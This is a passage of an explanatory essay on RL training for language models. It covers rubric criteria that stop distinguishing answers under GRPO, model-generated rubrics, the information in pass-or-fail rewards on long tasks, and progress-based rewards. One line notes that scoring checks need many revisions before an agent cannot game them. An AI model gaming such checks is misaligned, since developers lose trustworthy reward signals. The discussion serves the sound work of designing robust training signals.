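The two costs are closer for a single task. Mechanize estimates that the computing for 64 attempts costs $480, or $2,400 if the task is used five times. It concludes that laboratories should pay more for good tasks. Mechanize sells tasks, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but on its figures a cheap, broken task can waste more money than it saves.

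Managing people is a constraint as well as money. People who build environments told Barber and Denain that managing experts and checking their work is harder than finding them. For example, a lab has to make sure that contractors aren't copying a language model's answers. Each check used to score the agent also needs many revisions before it is hard to game.

### When a rubric stops teaching

A rubric can be reused until its criteria no longer distinguish between the policy's answers. Suppose a rubric gives 5 points for telling the parent of a feverish baby to get urgent care. If all sixteen answers sampled for the prompt do this, the points cancel out under GRPO, and raising them to 50 would change nothing. A criterion that every answer fails also has no effect.

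*RuACT* (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical questions, with eight answers to each, and measured how often all eight got the same verdict on a criterion. All eight failed 25% of the criteria and met another 36%, so about 61% of the judge's verdicts made no difference to training.

When every answer fails a criterion, sampling more answers doesn't help much. The researchers sampled 64 new answers from the untrained model for each such case, and at least one answer met the criterion in only 21% of cases. But when they put the criterion in the prompt, the share of answers that met it rose from about 1% to 91%, so the model could meet it but rarely did without being told.

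Whole tasks stop being useful in the same way. Several people told Barber and Denain that they want a model to succeed at least 2–3% of the time before training it on a task. One suggested dropping the task once success reaches about 70%. Mechanize has said that a typical training run uses each task only a couple of times.

A rubric can also become outdated when training produces new faults it doesn't cover, such as the extra false claims in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments. This can happen even while some of its criteria still distinguish between answers. Somebody has to notice each new fault, add a criterion for it and check that the addition doesn't cause another problem.

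### Having models write the criteria

Having a language model write the rubrics can save experts' time, but a rubric written without sample answers can make judging worse. In *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o pick the better of two answers. It was right 55.6% of the time without a rubric, 42.9% with a rubric it had written from the question alone, and 66.8% when it had also seen sample answers before writing the rubric.

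The full method reached 73.3%. It splits any criterion that more than two of eight sample answers meet, and removes criteria that overlap or seem to favour worse answers. To find criteria that favour worse answers without human labels, it assumes that GPT-4o's answers are better than a small Llama model's, so it would also discard a criterion for something the Llama model really did better.

*RubricHub* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) produced rubrics for about 110,000 questions. Several models wrote criteria while looking at sample answers, and another step merged the criteria. A model then examined two of the best answers to each question and added criteria for what made them exceptional. For example, "Is the code correct?" might become "Does the code handle this particular edge case efficiently?"

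A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model first imitated answers that scored well on these rubrics and then trained on the rubric scores. Its HealthBench score rose from 22.8 to 69.3, compared with 67.2 for GPT-5. In a separate comparison on the same questions, the new rubrics led to a score of 62.1 and those from *Rubrics as Rewards* to 47.7. HealthBench is itself scored by rubric, so it probably exaggerates the overall improvement. On GPQA-Diamond, which has an answer key, the version trained on science scored 58.5 and GPT-5 scored 85.7. People still supplied many of the questions, through existing collections of chats and other data, and the researchers supplied the principles for writing rubrics.

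A question like "explain machine learning" is too broad for a short list of criteria to cover every good answer, but a model that tries to narrow the question may refer to a document that doesn't exist. *QUBRIC* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) took key points from four stronger models' answers and built a realistic scenario around one or two of those points. A model then wrote criteria by comparing a stronger model's answer with the policy's. The researchers kept only questions on which the policy passed 20–50% of the time.

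The new method raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score on ArenaHard's difficult requests from 71.0 to 76.5, while training with rubrics for the original questions lowered it to 68.6. The new method slightly lowered the model's score on strict formatting instructions, from 84.0 to 82.3. The 8,000 training questions started as requests in the ShareGPT collection. For a shopping assistant, people also had to write the initial examples, a grading guideline and a test of 200 questions.

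*Rubrics on Trial* starts with only one question and an empty rubric. A model proposes a criterion, and the system tests it by comparing answers that meet it with answers that don't. In one comparison, the system takes an answer that meets the criterion and removes the relevant part. In the other, it takes a strong answer that deliberately ignores the criterion and edits it to comply. The system keeps the criterion only if meeting it improves the answer in both comparisons. This prevents a rubric from requiring two steps of reasoning when one would do.

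The researchers tested part of this idea by adding a plausible but harmful criterion to existing rubrics. On HealthBench, a DeepSeek model identified the better rubric 40% of the time when it read the two versions, and 91% of the time when it compared answers written to satisfy them. The researchers also report better results after training. The method doesn't need an expert for each new question, but this test relied on physicians' rubrics to establish which version was better.

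*RuACT* tries to get more use out of existing rubrics. If every answer fails a criterion, a copy of the model gets that criterion in its prompt, and training moves the model towards the copy's word choices. If every answer meets a criterion, a model breaks it into finer ones. Across four medical and science benchmarks, this raised the average score to 59.1, compared with 56.5 for ordinary GRPO. On the two medical benchmarks, a simpler method that discards groups of answers with identical total scores did nearly as well (47.8 against 48.2).

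No person has to revise the rubrics during this training, though people still choose the questions and design the process. The finer criteria also become less useful for telling answers apart as training continues. The share of newly proposed criteria that all eight answers already met rose from 43% early in training to 54% by the end. Separating the answers also doesn't guarantee that the scores rank them correctly. With finer criteria that belonged to other parts of the rubrics, the scores separated more answers but agreed less with an independent judge about which were better.

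These methods use strong models to define a good answer, which replaces much of the writing that experts would otherwise do. Experts are still needed to find mistakes that the models share and to build tests that don't depend on the same models.

### One result after a long task

Even a plentiful reward may tell the policy very little. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If a policy passes with probability p, the average information in a pass-or-fail result is:

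bits = −p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

A pass-or-fail result provides an average of 1 bit of information when the chance of passing is 50%, but only 0.08 bits when it is 1%, because the result is then nearly always the expected failure. The amount depends only on the chance of passing, so a month-long project provides no more information than a one-line answer that is equally likely to pass.

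Long tasks also tend to have lower pass rates. Suppose each step independently succeeds 90% of the time, and the agent gets a reward only if every step succeeds.

| Steps | Chance of success | Bits per attempt | Attempts per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 0.93 | 3 |
| 50 | 0.5% | 0.05 | 194 |
| 100 | 0.003% | 0.0004 | about 38,000 |

Learning from text provides much more information than learning from pass-or-fail verdicts. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) estimates that a model can learn about 3 bits from each token late in its general training. By that estimate, a 1,000-token expert answer could provide about 3,000 bits, while 320 pass-or-fail verdicts provide at most 320 bits.

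These figures are upper limits, and the bits aren't equally useful. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) argues that most of what a model learns from text has little to do with succeeding at a given task, while a reward is entirely about success. That could explain why a few training steps sometimes produce large gains. But so few bits are enough only if the model can already almost do the task. Otherwise, developers still need demonstrations of similar work to train it on first.

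A rubric could in principle provide one bit per criterion, but GRPO uses only the total score. Rewarding progress during the attempt can help more. In *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching*, Fu, Frans and colleagues (2026) list the intermediate results in one reference solution to each problem. They split an attempt into segments and reward each segment for the new results it adds. An attempt that reaches the right answer by another route gets full credit, so the policy doesn't have to copy the reference.

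A small Qwen model solved 5.6% of generated mathematics problems with 16 linked steps before training. After training, it solved 8.4% if rewarded only at the end and 41.5% if rewarded for progress. On 24-step problems, the model rewarded only at the end solved 9.1%, and the one rewarded for progress solved 19.1%. On eight-step problems, the model rewarded only at the end did slightly better. Results on real competition problems were mixed.

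Fu and colleagues got their reference solutions from the program that generated the problems or from Gemini models. They suggest that the approach might also work outside verifiable domains. In those domains, an expert might have to write the reference solution. For a month-long business project, the expert could have to plan or complete the whole project before an agent could practise it.
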